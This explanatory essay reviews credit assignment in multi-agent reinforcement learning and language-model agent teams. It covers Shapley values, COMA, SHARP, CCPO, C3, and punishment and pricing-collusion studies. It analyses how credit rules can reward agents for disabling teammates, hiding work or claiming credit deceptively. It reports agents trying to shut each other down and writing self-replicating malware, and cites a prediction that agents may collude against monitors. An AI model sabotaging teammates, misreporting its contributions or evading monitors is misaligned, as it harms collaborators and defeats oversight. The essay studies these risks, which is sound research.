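*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the unique fair division with certain properties, including equal credit for equal contributors, no credit for an agent that changes nothing, and credits that add up to the total. An agent can still get less than it could have earned alone, as the victim does here, with 2.5 instead of 3. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on a theorem that rules this out only for convex games, in which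 an agent adds at least as much to a larger team as to a smaller one. The attack makes this game non-convex, because each worker adds less to the pair than it would earn alone.

The ranking proof does not apply to the Shapley value either. A difference reward compares actions by their effect on the full group, which is only one term in the Shapley average. The other terms measure the agent's effect on hypothetical smaller teams. An action that helps those teams enough can get more credit even if it harms the real team.

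Each agent's share also depends on how the calculation treats missing agents. If missing workers hold back instead of disappearing, and the calculation measures gains relative to everyone holding back, the attacker's share is −2 and the victim's is 0, the same as with difference rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves that the two methods agree whenever the group total is a sum of separate effects, one for each agent.

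The main practical obstacle to using Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. With n agents, finding one agent's exact value requires comparisons with 2^(n−1) possible teams, which is 4 for three agents and 524,288 for twenty. Most methods therefore sample some of the orders in which agents could join the team, or learn to predict what each team would earn. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability of existing Shapley methods to the large number of team values, and instead trains a model to satisfy the properties that define a Shapley value.

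### StarCraft and after

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which a separate agent controlled each unit. The group reward was the damage done to the enemy minus half the damage taken, plus bonuses for kills and for winning. Because the agents were rewarded for violence, the win rates measure how well they coordinated it.

COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles on four maps. The most informative comparison is with an otherwise identical method that used the ordinary baseline, which won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. COMA's win rate was higher on every map, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four. On the last map, both methods did worse than a simple hand-written strategy, which won 63%.

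Value decomposition methods soon overtook COMA. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) compared the methods on 14 harder battles. Two value decomposition methods, VDN and QMIX, clearly outperformed COMA overall, and so did even independent Q-learning. In results published with *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), COMA won 1% or less of its games in nine of the battles. With three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, it won 1%, compared with 84% for VDN and 97% for QMIX.

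This comparison did not isolate the effect of the credit rules. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute COMA's poor results to its need for fresh experience from the current policies, while the other methods can reuse old battles. Independent Q-learning also beat COMA, despite having no special method for assigning credit among agents. Rashid and colleagues add that a fully central critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents, although Foerster and colleagues had found that exploration was the limiting factor.

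Pu and colleagues later combined a decomposed critic with policies that can learn from old experience. Their method clearly beat COMA and roughly matched QMIX on most tasks, and one version still used the counterfactual advantage. COMA is now used mainly for comparison, for example in *HLSMAC* (2025), a newer StarCraft benchmark.

The underlying comparisons are still in use. *CASI* (2026) applies Shapley credit to a language model's searches, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) scores each worker in a team of language models by comparing the team's result with and without that worker.

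## Can contribution-based credit teach agents to harm their own team?

An agent that harms a teammate usually lowers the group's total, so a credit rule based on that total discourages the harm, as in the two-worker game. But an agent's contribution is the difference between what the team earns with it and what the team would earn without it. An agent can increase that difference by helping the team or by making the team less able to earn without it.

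### Making a colleague useless

In a constructed example, agents A and B work as a team for two steps. In the first step, A can disable B, which lowers the team's reward by 1. In the second step, either agent working alone earns the team 5, and the two together earn 8. The developer trains A on difference rewards, calculated separately at each step by subtracting what the team would earn if A were absent from what it actually earns. Without A, the team would earn 0 in the first step.

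| First action | Team reward, step 1 | Team reward, step 2 | Step 2 without the agent | Team return | Sum of difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables colleague | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −1 + (5 − 0) = 4 |
| Leaves colleague alone | 0 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 + (8 − 5) = 3 |

Disabling the colleague halves the team's return but raises the agent's training reward from 3 to 4. With the colleague disabled, the team would produce nothing without the agent, so the agent gets credit for all 5. If the agent leaves the colleague alone, the colleague could produce 5 without it, so the agent gets credit only for the extra 3.

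An agent's action cannot change the amount subtracted within the same step, but here the first action lowers the amount subtracted in the second step from 5 to 0. Harming a teammate increases the agent's credit whenever it reduces the reward the team would get without the agent by more than it reduces the team's actual reward. In this case, the two reductions are 5 and 4.

The problem gets worse as agents give more weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of γ, disabling the colleague scores −1 + 5γ and leaving it alone scores 3γ, so disabling scores higher whenever γ is above 1/2. The result also depends on the default action used for comparison. If the default is to work normally, the second-step difference is zero in both cases, so disabling scores −1 and leaving the colleague alone scores 0. A default of standing idle has the same effect as the agent's absence.

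### Comparing whole histories

The incentive disappears if the developer compares the team's whole history with one in which the agent was absent from the start. In that history, nobody would have disabled the colleague, and the team would have earned 0 and then 5. Disabling the colleague therefore scores 4 − 5 = −1, and leaving the colleague alone scores 8 − 5 = 3. The difference of 4 equals the team's full loss from the disabling. Wolpert and Tumer's effect sets, which replace everything an agent's action influences later, apply the same idea.

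COMA avoids the problem if its critic is accurate. The critic should predict a return of 4 if the agent disables its colleague and 8 if it leaves the colleague alone. For an agent that disables the colleague half the time, the advantage is −2 for disabling and +2 for leaving the colleague alone.

But the critic has to predict what follows actions the agents may rarely take. Castellini and colleagues checked COMA's critics against estimates of the true returns in their two grid tasks, using situations the agents encountered in play and states and actions drawn at random. The critics overestimated most returns in the landmark task and underestimated most in the prey task. In the disabling example, if the critic overestimated the return from disabling by more than 4 and got the other return right, the agent would learn to do it.

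Castellini and colleagues state a theorem that training with their method, Dr.Reinforce, converges to a local optimum of the group's return, but the theorem relies on their flawed baseline proof. If the theorem held, training could not settle on disabling here, because the return falls steadily as disabling becomes more likely. But with exact rewards, the expected update reflects the immediate loss of 1 and not the 3 that the team loses in the next step.

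Dr.Reinforce would therefore still discourage disabling in this example, though less than it should. If disabling instead gained the team 1 immediately, perhaps because the agent took over the colleague's supplies, the team would earn 6 in total instead of 8, but the update would favour disabling.

### A smaller total and a larger share

Under the Shapley value, an agent can gain credit by making its team worse off, even within a single step. In another constructed example, two agents write software together, and one can keep its notes in a form only it can use. Private notes raise what that agent could produce alone by 3 and lower what the pair produces by 1.

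| Agent's notes | Agent alone | Colleague alone | Together | Agent's share | Colleague's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Private | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Half of the agent's share depends on what it would produce alone, and the other half on how much it adds to its colleague's output. Private notes raise the first amount by 3 and lower the second by 1, so the agent's share rises by ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1, while its colleague's falls by 2. A plain difference reward that uses the agent's absence as the default ranks the two choices correctly, giving 8 − 3 = 5 for shared notes and 7 − 3 = 4 for private ones.

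In a larger team, the real team's output has even less weight. With five agents, an agent's effect on the full team accounts for a fifth of the average.

Sabotage can increase an agent's Shapley share even when it reduces the total to be divided. In one example, the total falls from 8 to 7 while the agent's share rises from 3 to 4. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that this cannot happen because sabotage reduces the total. That argument holds for an action that only lowers the full team's output, but not in general.

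The paper's proposed procedure for simulating smaller teams protects against some sabotage. To simulate a team without a given agent, it replays the run up to that agent's first turn, then replaces the agent's messages with neutral ones. Suppose the agent keeps shared notes but breaks its colleague's tools, so that the colleague produces 0 alone and the pair produces 7. If the estimate of what the colleague could do alone includes this damage, the agent's share rises from 3 to 4, as before. Under the paper's procedure, the colleague's tools still work in the simulation without the agent, so the agent's share falls to 2.5. The procedure would not correct for damage left over from an earlier run.

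The framework also divides each agent's credit among its messages, using a judge's labels. This division does not change the agent's total credit, so it would not remove the incentive to keep private notes. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

### Removing an agent from a language-model team

To avoid the cost of exact Shapley values, two methods from 2026 remove one agent at a time.

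*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents SHARP, a training method in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers use tools to carry them out. One language model plays every role. To credit a worker, SHARP masks that worker's messages and checks whether the team's answer is correct without them. The worker gets 1 if the answer is right only with its messages, −1 if it is right only without them, and 0 if they make no difference. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. Every agent also gets a reward for a correct team answer and another for valid tool calls.

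SHARP averaged 32.56 points on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit. On one of them, MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, about 48% when only the planner or only the workers received it, and 50.8% when both did. The share of worker calls with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The paper describes these calls as "harmful", but an honest mistake would get the same label as sabotage.

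This rule gives workers no credit for backing each other up. If two workers each find the answer, masking either one changes nothing, so both get 0. If only one finds it, that worker gets 1. A worker can therefore gain from another worker's failure as long as the team still answers correctly. Masking also leaves the other agents' messages in place. If one worker misled another, which in SHARP it could do only indirectly through the planner, the misled worker would still be wrong when the first was masked, so the first would look indispensable. This is the same problem as in the disabling example, though nothing in SHARP's results suggests that its workers learned to do this.

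In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) study a pair of language models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone.

The Solver produces its solo answer without seeing the Thinker's message, so nothing the Thinker writes in that run can lower the score it has to beat. Li and colleagues need this condition to prove that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, and the disabling example violates it. The Thinker would still benefit if the Solver gradually lost its ability to work alone, but a naive learner gets no credit for causing that. The Solver's reward depends partly on its solo answers, which gives it an incentive to keep that ability.

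CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, across four base models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, the results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gains are weak evidence that the method helps. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy and the resources used in training, but not how the agents treated each other.

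### Replacing one message and running the team again

A developer can also keep every agent and change only one message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called C3, which records everything the agents read and write. To credit a message, C3 returns to the point just before it, samples several alternatives from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others.

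In the disabling example, the return would be 4 if the agent disabled its colleague and 8 if it left the colleague alone, so disabling would get a credit of −4 and leaving the colleague alone would get +4. Later agents choose their actions in response to each alternative, so the comparison includes any harm caused by changes in their behavior.

Chen and colleagues also prove what goes wrong when a developer removes an agent instead. Removal changes what later agents read, which shifts the credit for every message the agent might have sent at that point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change which message gets the most credit, but it can differ from one point in the run to another. This difference lets an agent gain from harming a teammate under step-by-step difference rewards, because its first action takes it to a point where removing it would hurt the team more.

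C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500 with a two-agent team, averaged over five training runs. A method that gave every message in a run the same score reached 74.5%. Chen and colleagues compared C3's ranking of alternative messages with a more thorough estimate based on 16 further runs of each message. The rank correlation with that estimate was 0.69 for C3 and 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

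The rankings were less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the repeated runs into halves and ranked the opening agent's messages separately in each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message made little difference to the result, so there was almost no difference between messages for the method to detect.

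The method also needs a complete record. Suppose an agent deletes a file on an outside server and the reset does not restore it. Every alternative to a later message would then start with the file missing, so the comparison would treat the damage as part of the starting conditions. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee in such cases.

A developer with only text logs may be unable to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the team succeeds every time. The logs do not show what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action on the same flip. In one possible world, always taking the first action would succeed every time and always taking the second would succeed half the time. In another, the reverse is true. Both worlds produce the same logs, so collecting more of them would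 not help.

### Claiming credit and hiding work

Anderson predicts a different kind of harm when several agents share a task and training rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. Agents might free-ride, claim credit deceptively or disguise their work so that others cannot take credit for it. In Anderson's example, automated researchers can see each other's code changes. If training reinforces the runs with the best contributions, the agents may learn to make their own contributions harder to recognise. Anderson reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

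The risk that agents learn to harm their team depends on how the developer measures contributions. If a person or another model judges them from a transcript, an agent can gain by exaggerating its role. If the developer removes the agent and runs the team again, boasting has no effect unless it changes the final answer. Li and colleagues argue that such comparisons discourage free-riding, because an agent that adds nothing gets no credit. Hiding work is harder to prevent, because an agent's measured contribution can rise if its teammates cannot use its work without it.

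Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, a method in which the agents' own judgments affect their rewards. The Thinker and the Solver each score themselves and each other. Both agents get +1 if a separate check finds the answer right and −1 if it finds the answer wrong. The agent with the higher combined score then gets slightly more credit for a right answer and slightly more blame for a wrong one.

Suppose both agents give themselves and each other a score of 1, and the method weighs self-scores and partner scores equally. Each then gets half the credit. If the Thinker lowers its score for the Solver to 0, its own share rises to two-thirds. SEPO multiplies this change by 0.2, so after a right answer the Thinker gains about 0.03. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 2, which is far more, and neither agent would gain by spoiling the answer to win a larger share.

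However, the training algorithm may strengthen this incentive. It compares several attempts at the same problem and scales the differences between their rewards. If every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because of the scores the agents give themselves and each other. Training could therefore teach the agents to underrate each other on problems the pair already solves reliably. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit self- and peer-scoring, but their results cover only accuracy.

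Anderson doubts that adding another model to monitor for bad behaviour would solve the problem. As long as the behaviour brings high reward, agents have an incentive to learn subtler versions of it or to collude against the monitor.

### Rewarding influence over others

A developer could also credit an agent for changing what its colleagues do. Jaques and colleagues (2019) proposed rewarding social influence directly. Chen and colleagues measure influence as the mutual information between an agent's message and a colleague's response, which is how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the response. They use this measure only to check whether the colleague takes notice of the message.

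Mutual information does not distinguish help from harm. Suppose an agent tells its colleague to carry on 90% of the time and to stop 10% of the time, and the colleague always obeys. One way to score a single message is by how surprising the response would be to someone who knew only these frequencies. "Carry on" then scores log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and "stop" scores log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits.

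An influence reward of this kind would encourage the interruption even if it stopped useful work. Average influence is highest, at 1 bit, when the agent stops its colleague half the time. A group reward could outweigh this incentive if the lost work mattered enough. A successful threat also changes its target's behaviour, so an influence reward on its own could encourage threats.

This calculation shows only what the formula permits. In practice, the outcome would depend on how heavily the developer weighted influence and what else the agents were rewarded for.

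### What the experiments measured

None of the studies of difference rewards, counterfactual baselines or language-model teams described so far counted attacks on teammates. In Castellini and colleagues' landmark task, the team lost reward when two agents collided, but the published results give the total reward, not the number of collisions. The language-model studies mostly measured whether the team got the right answer, and an agent could have made a colleague less useful without lowering that score.

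Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists five ways in which teams of LLM agents exploit their rewards: starting agents that do no useful work, free-riding, padding messages, making needless tool calls, and drifting together with the model that judges them. None of the five involves harming a teammate. The list is based on a selection of 84 works, so it doesn't rule out such harm, and researchers who track only accuracy could easily miss it.

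Language-model agents sometimes sabotage each other. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents sharing a codebase were told to pursue conflicting goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Because their instructions conflicted, their behaviour is not evidence about contribution-based credit.

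Combat games do not provide that evidence either, because agents such as Foerster and colleagues' StarCraft units attack the other side by design.

To test this directly, researchers could give each agent an action that disables a teammate and lowers the group reward. They could then train otherwise identical teams with either the group reward, step-by-step difference rewards with absence as the default, or COMA, and count how often agents use the action. If the arithmetic of the disabling example also holds for learning agents, those trained on step-by-step difference rewards should disable teammates more often than the others.

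## When do agents learn to punish, if the benefit of punishing comes later?

An attack that brings a reward now can still lower an agent's return if the victim retaliates later. But retaliation prevents attacks only if the attacker learns that its attack caused the later loss. The victim also has to learn that punishing the attacker brings better treatment afterwards, even though punishing often lowers the victim's own reward at first. Whether agents learn these things depends on how long after an action the credit rule can still link a reward to it.

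### How far ahead credit must reach

In the original two-worker game, a partner that plays grim trigger responds to one attack by attacking forever. This deters a worker whose discount factor is above 1/3, assuming the worker gets credit for every later round. The table shows what happens if the developer cuts credit off sooner.

| Rounds that count | Return from attacking | Return from holding back | Peace wins if γ is above |
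|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | never |
| 2 | 4 + γ | 3 + 3γ | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 + γ + γ² | 3 + 3γ + 3γ² | 0.37 |
| All | 4 + γ/(1 − γ) | 3/(1 − γ) | 0.33 |

If only the current round counts, attacking scores 1 more whatever the discount factor, and even the harshest retaliation can't deter it.

Q-learning updates its estimate for an action before the later rewards arrive, moving it towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation. At γ = 0.9, a worker with accurate estimates values continued peace at 30 and permanent retaliation at 10. Attacking is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 and holding back is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. But if all its estimates start at zero, its first tries bring 4 for attacking and 3 for holding back, so attacking looks better until the worker has learned what the later rounds are like. The worker also needs to remember the last round,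 because otherwise it can't tell peace from retaliation and the later rounds add the same amount to both actions.

Victims easily learn to hit back in this game, because hitting back at a persistent attacker earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Punishment is harder to learn when it lowers the punisher's immediate reward. Suppose a worker that always holds back can give up 1 point of reward to fine an attacker, and the attacker stops for good after k fines. The worker gets −1 in each of those k rounds and 3 in every round afterwards, compared with 0 per round if it puts up with the attacks. Fining brings the higher return when γ^k is above 1/4, where γ is the discount factor. This condition holds for up to 137 fines when γ is 0.99, 13 when it is 0.9 and one when it is 0.5.

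If the attacker changes its behavior only between training episodes, the benefit of punishing it isn't included in the return for the episode in which the punishment happens, so a naive learner gets no credit for that benefit at any discount factor. Opponent shaping is meant to supply that credit. Larger groups also have a second-order free-rider problem. Everyone benefits when an attacker stops, but only the punisher loses reward by punishing, so each agent does best by leaving the punishing to others.

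### Pricing algorithms that answer a price cut

The best-known evidence that independent learners can acquire both lessons comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Undercutting a rival resembles an attack because it takes the rival's customers, and a price cut in return takes customers from the undercutter.

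In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices, with only the two prices from the previous period as input. Each learned from its own profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. They chose at random at first and gradually explored less. A session ended when neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In their main setting, the programs ended up earning about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition.

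To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. At one common starting price, 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut lowered the undercutter's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

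Calvano and colleagues also varied the discount factor. In this market, grim trigger could sustain the full cartel price only at a discount factor of about 0.40 or more. At 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding to the available prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. The extra profit rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which the researchers attributed to a change in how quickly the programs overwrote old estimates. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, also made only modest extra profits.

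None of the programs learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing any deviation forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration would sooner or later have triggered a long price war, so programs that kept experimenting had to learn to restart cooperation. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning firms do learn to return permanently to the competitive price after any deviation.

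### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. The rival answered a forced price cut with a cut of its own in 1,013 pairs, and the original cut lost money in 92% of pairs, confirming the basic pattern.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one firm to raise its price to the cartel level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after an attack. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in this market. A price rise takes nothing from the rival, so cutting prices in response isn't retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule could legitimately respond to any departure from the agreed price, but they also found other problems.

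In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 combinations of past prices. These pairs would therefore have returned to high prices after any disturbance, as they did after a price war. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of sessions and took it as evidence that the programs could restart cooperation. Some of this tendency to return comes from the set-up, since pairs with randomly filled tables of estimates returned to their starting prices 70% of the time. Trained pairs did so 99% of the time and almost three times as fast.

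The deterrence was also incomplete. A one-period price cut lost money, but a firm that knew its rival's strategy could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by planning its whole sequence of prices around that strategy. In five pairs trained to Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the possible gain was smaller, at 10.4%. When the trained programs played against a scripted firm that used grim trigger, 77% undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war.

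The responses depended heavily on the partner. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the cartel price, frozen programs scored 0.67 with the partner they had trained with and 0.13 with a partner from another run. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar fall when they swapped partners, from 85% of the extra profit to about 20%, but most of the lost profit returned once the new pairs had learned together.

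Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection that prices simply drift back to a resting point. After a small forced cut, both firms cut further before prices recovered, and the researchers thought drift would not explain this. But prices also fell well below their starting level after a forced rise, so a dip on the way back is not specific to punishment. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered a different challenge by reaffirming that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Their strongest remaining evidence is probably the effect of the discount factor, which the 2026 audit did not test because it used 0.95 throughout.

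The trained pairs learned strategies that make a simple price cut unprofitable, so delayed credit can restrain some attacks. There is much weaker evidence that the programs learned to punish *because* it improves a rival's later behaviour. A firm that expects its rival to charge less has an immediate reason to charge less itself, just as a worker under attack earns more by hitting back.

### Envy and guilt as early signals

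A developer can avoid the delay by changing the training reward so that punishing pays at once. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this by making agents dislike unequal earnings. With N agents, agent i trains on

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

r_i is the agent's own reward at that step, and e is a running total of rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The sums cover all the other agents. The α term lowers an agent's training reward when it has earned less than others, as a simple model of envy, and the β term lowers it when the agent has earned more, as a simple model of guilt. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

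Groups of five policy-gradient agents played Cleanup and Harvest with a fining beam that took 1 reward from the user and 50 from the target. An agent trained on its own reward has no immediate reason to use this beam, and McKee and colleagues' selfish agents soon stopped firing it. An envious agent does have an immediate reason. Suppose it and three others have recent earnings of 0, while a fifth agent has earned 10 by stripping the apples. At α = 5, the envious agent's training reward is −12.5. If it fines the fifth agent, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind each of the other three, but it is no longer behind the fifth, so its training reward rises to −4.75. It gains 7.75 in the same step, even if the fine never changes anyone's behaviour.

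In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. Guilt led agents to restrain themselves instead of punishing others. When all five agents in Cleanup felt guilt, two of them consistently cleaned the river, and total reward was high without such losses. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, and envy didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an idle agent doesn't teach it that cleaning is worthwhile. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

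Hughes and colleagues argue that envy and guilt act as an early warning against overharvesting, which brings apples now and an empty map much later. Both signals respond as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When they delayed the inequity signal to test this, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that timing matters, and a more direct test than most experiments on delayed credit. But it doesn't mean the agents got better at learning about distant consequences, because an agent that overharvests near an envious one only has to connect its behaviour with a fine of 50 that arrives soon afterwards.

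Envy is also a poor guide to who deserves punishment, because it depends on who has more and not on how they got it. In one of Hughes and colleagues' smaller games, one player started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button to destroy the richer player's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it, although it brought them no apples. This is aggression rather than retaliation, because the richer player had done nothing to them, and it resembles the spite that relative reward can encourage.

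### Paying agents to punish

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) separated punishment from the agents' other choices. Five deep Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Depending on the experiment, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), a player from another game (third-party punishment), or either after every round. In some versions, agents also chose their partners using public reputations.

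An agent lost 10 when it punished another agent, and the target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher received either 7 or 12 in return, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also raised the punisher's reputation by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent could therefore lose 3 at first but attract more partners later because of its higher reputation.

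Dasgupta and Musolesi found that the delayed benefit of punishing was not enough for agents to learn it. When justified punishment reduced the punisher's reward by a net 3, no population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even with reputation and partner choice. When it increased the punisher's reward by a net 2, every population reached cooperation.

| Type of punishment (net gain of 2) | Cooperation | Total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
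|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | High, but lowest of the three | Highest | Common early, then almost none |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower | Continued |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued |

With direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. From around episode 140 they learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose sharply from about episode 350. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer chances to earn the bonus, and punishment faded. Some agents then resumed defecting. Without partner choice, the population went through small cycles of defection and punishment.

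The failure at a net cost of 3 fits the idea that agents struggle to learn from delayed benefits, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Agents never came to prefer punishers in general as partners, so the delayed benefit may have been too small to learn from. The network that decided whether to punish also had no reputations in its input, because Dasgupta and Musolesi had removed them when including them made cooperation worse.

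A fine can pay the punisher directly too. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien let each player name an action that it would fine. If its partner took that action, 2 points moved from the partner to the player. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 1.5 and the cooperator got −0.5, while mutual cooperation earned each player 1. A fine for defecting swapped the first two payoffs within the same round, leaving the defector with −0.5 and the cooperator with 1.5. Q-learning pairs reached full cooperation after about 500 steps.

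But players could also fine cooperation, which earns 2 points against a partner that cooperates. Dasgupta and Musolesi's scheme avoids that incentive by rewarding only the punishment of defectors, so someone must decide in advance what counts as defection.

Schmid and colleagues say that trial-and-error learners are unlikely to discover reciprocity without such fines, because reciprocity requires reasoning about how one's behaviour affects others. Their two-player experiments can't show this, because the agents had no record of the previous round and so could not have reciprocated. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents, which could see earlier moves and choose partners, learned something like tit-for-tat from their own payoffs alone.

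### When the size of rewards changes

A fixed fine deters an attack only if it is large enough compared with what the attacker gains. If every payoff in the two-worker game became ten times larger, attacking would bring an extra 10 instead of 1, and a fine of 2 would no longer deter it.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that sets the size of the penalty from the agents' rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported one. The method adds the lowest reply to the sender's training reward and makes the opposite adjustment for the neighbour.

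Suppose one worker keeps attacking a peaceful partner. The attacker reports 4 and the victim replies 0 − 4 = −4, so the attacker's training reward falls from 4 to 0 and the victim's rises from 0 to 4. A worker now scores 3 more by holding back than by attacking, whether its partner is peaceful (3 instead of 0) or violent (4 instead of 1). This holds at any discount factor, even zero. Altmann and colleagues describe their approach as adjusting immediate payoffs so that learners don't have to work out the long-term effects.

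DRIVE was tested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a twelve-agent version of Harvest, with each method run 20 times. The rewards grew, shrank, jumped or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. MATE, an earlier method with fixed incentives, did about as well when rewards stayed the same, but its agents cooperated less under almost every kind of change.

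Agents trained with Hughes and colleagues' inequity formula also did badly, but more because the guilt penalty was too small than because rewards changed. In Altmann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 0, the exploited agent gets −3, and agents that both cooperate get −1 each. At β = 0.05, guilt lowers the exploiter's reward only to −0.15, which is still better than the reward for cooperating. Cooperating would be better only if β were above 1/3. The game also has no separate fine that envious agents could use to restrain a defector.

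DRIVE discourages attacks without teaching agents to retaliate. A worker under attack scores 4 if it doesn't retaliate and 1 if it does, so it learns to tolerate the attack. Against an attacker not trained with DRIVE, it could be as easy to exploit as an agent trained on group reward. The method also relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send a false reply and impose an undeserved penalty on another, which would be a form of attack.

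### A failure to learn sharing

Reciprocal help raises the same credit problem as punishment, because the giver gives something up first and benefits later. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) put four agents on a grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter. The agents could leave berries at a central point for others to pick up. Each agent received its main reward, which rose steeply with the number of kinds of berry it held, only at the end of an episode.

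In ten runs of 7,000 episodes, each with a different random seed, the agents learned to hoard. They almost stopped dropping berries, although sharing could have left them all better off.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support this kind of delayed credit. But their experiment had no version that rewarded sharing immediately, and the agents explored little beyond their own quarter. They may rarely have experienced a successful exchange, in which case even a perfect credit rule would have had few successes to credit. Hughes and colleagues' delay test is stronger evidence about timing because the only thing it changed was when the signal arrived.

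### Punishments that training never tests

Successful deterrence creates the problem that Macé and colleagues warn of: training does not select against a harsh punishment that agents never carry out.

Suppose one worker would respond to an attack by destroying 3 units of its partner's pay, and another would destroy 300. Either loss exceeds the 1 unit the partner gains by attacking, so a partner that has learned this doesn't attack. Both workers then earn 3 per round and receive identical training signals. If they later meet a partner that attacks by mistake once every 100 rounds, the milder response reduces that partner's pay by an average of 0.03 per round, while the harsher one reduces it by 3, which is everything the partner would have earned from peace.

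Mistakes during training can correct some harsh policies. If two grim-trigger workers have a 1% chance per round of an accidental attack, they can expect about 100 peaceful rounds before permanent conflict. Over 1,000 rounds, each would average a reward of about 1.2 per round instead of nearly 3, so training would favour a more forgiving policy. Calvano and colleagues give this explanation for why their programs never learned grim trigger. But when each agent is trained only on its own reward, mistakes correct a punishment only if it also hurts the punisher. If destroying 300 lowers the punisher's reward no more than destroying 3, training won't favour the milder response.

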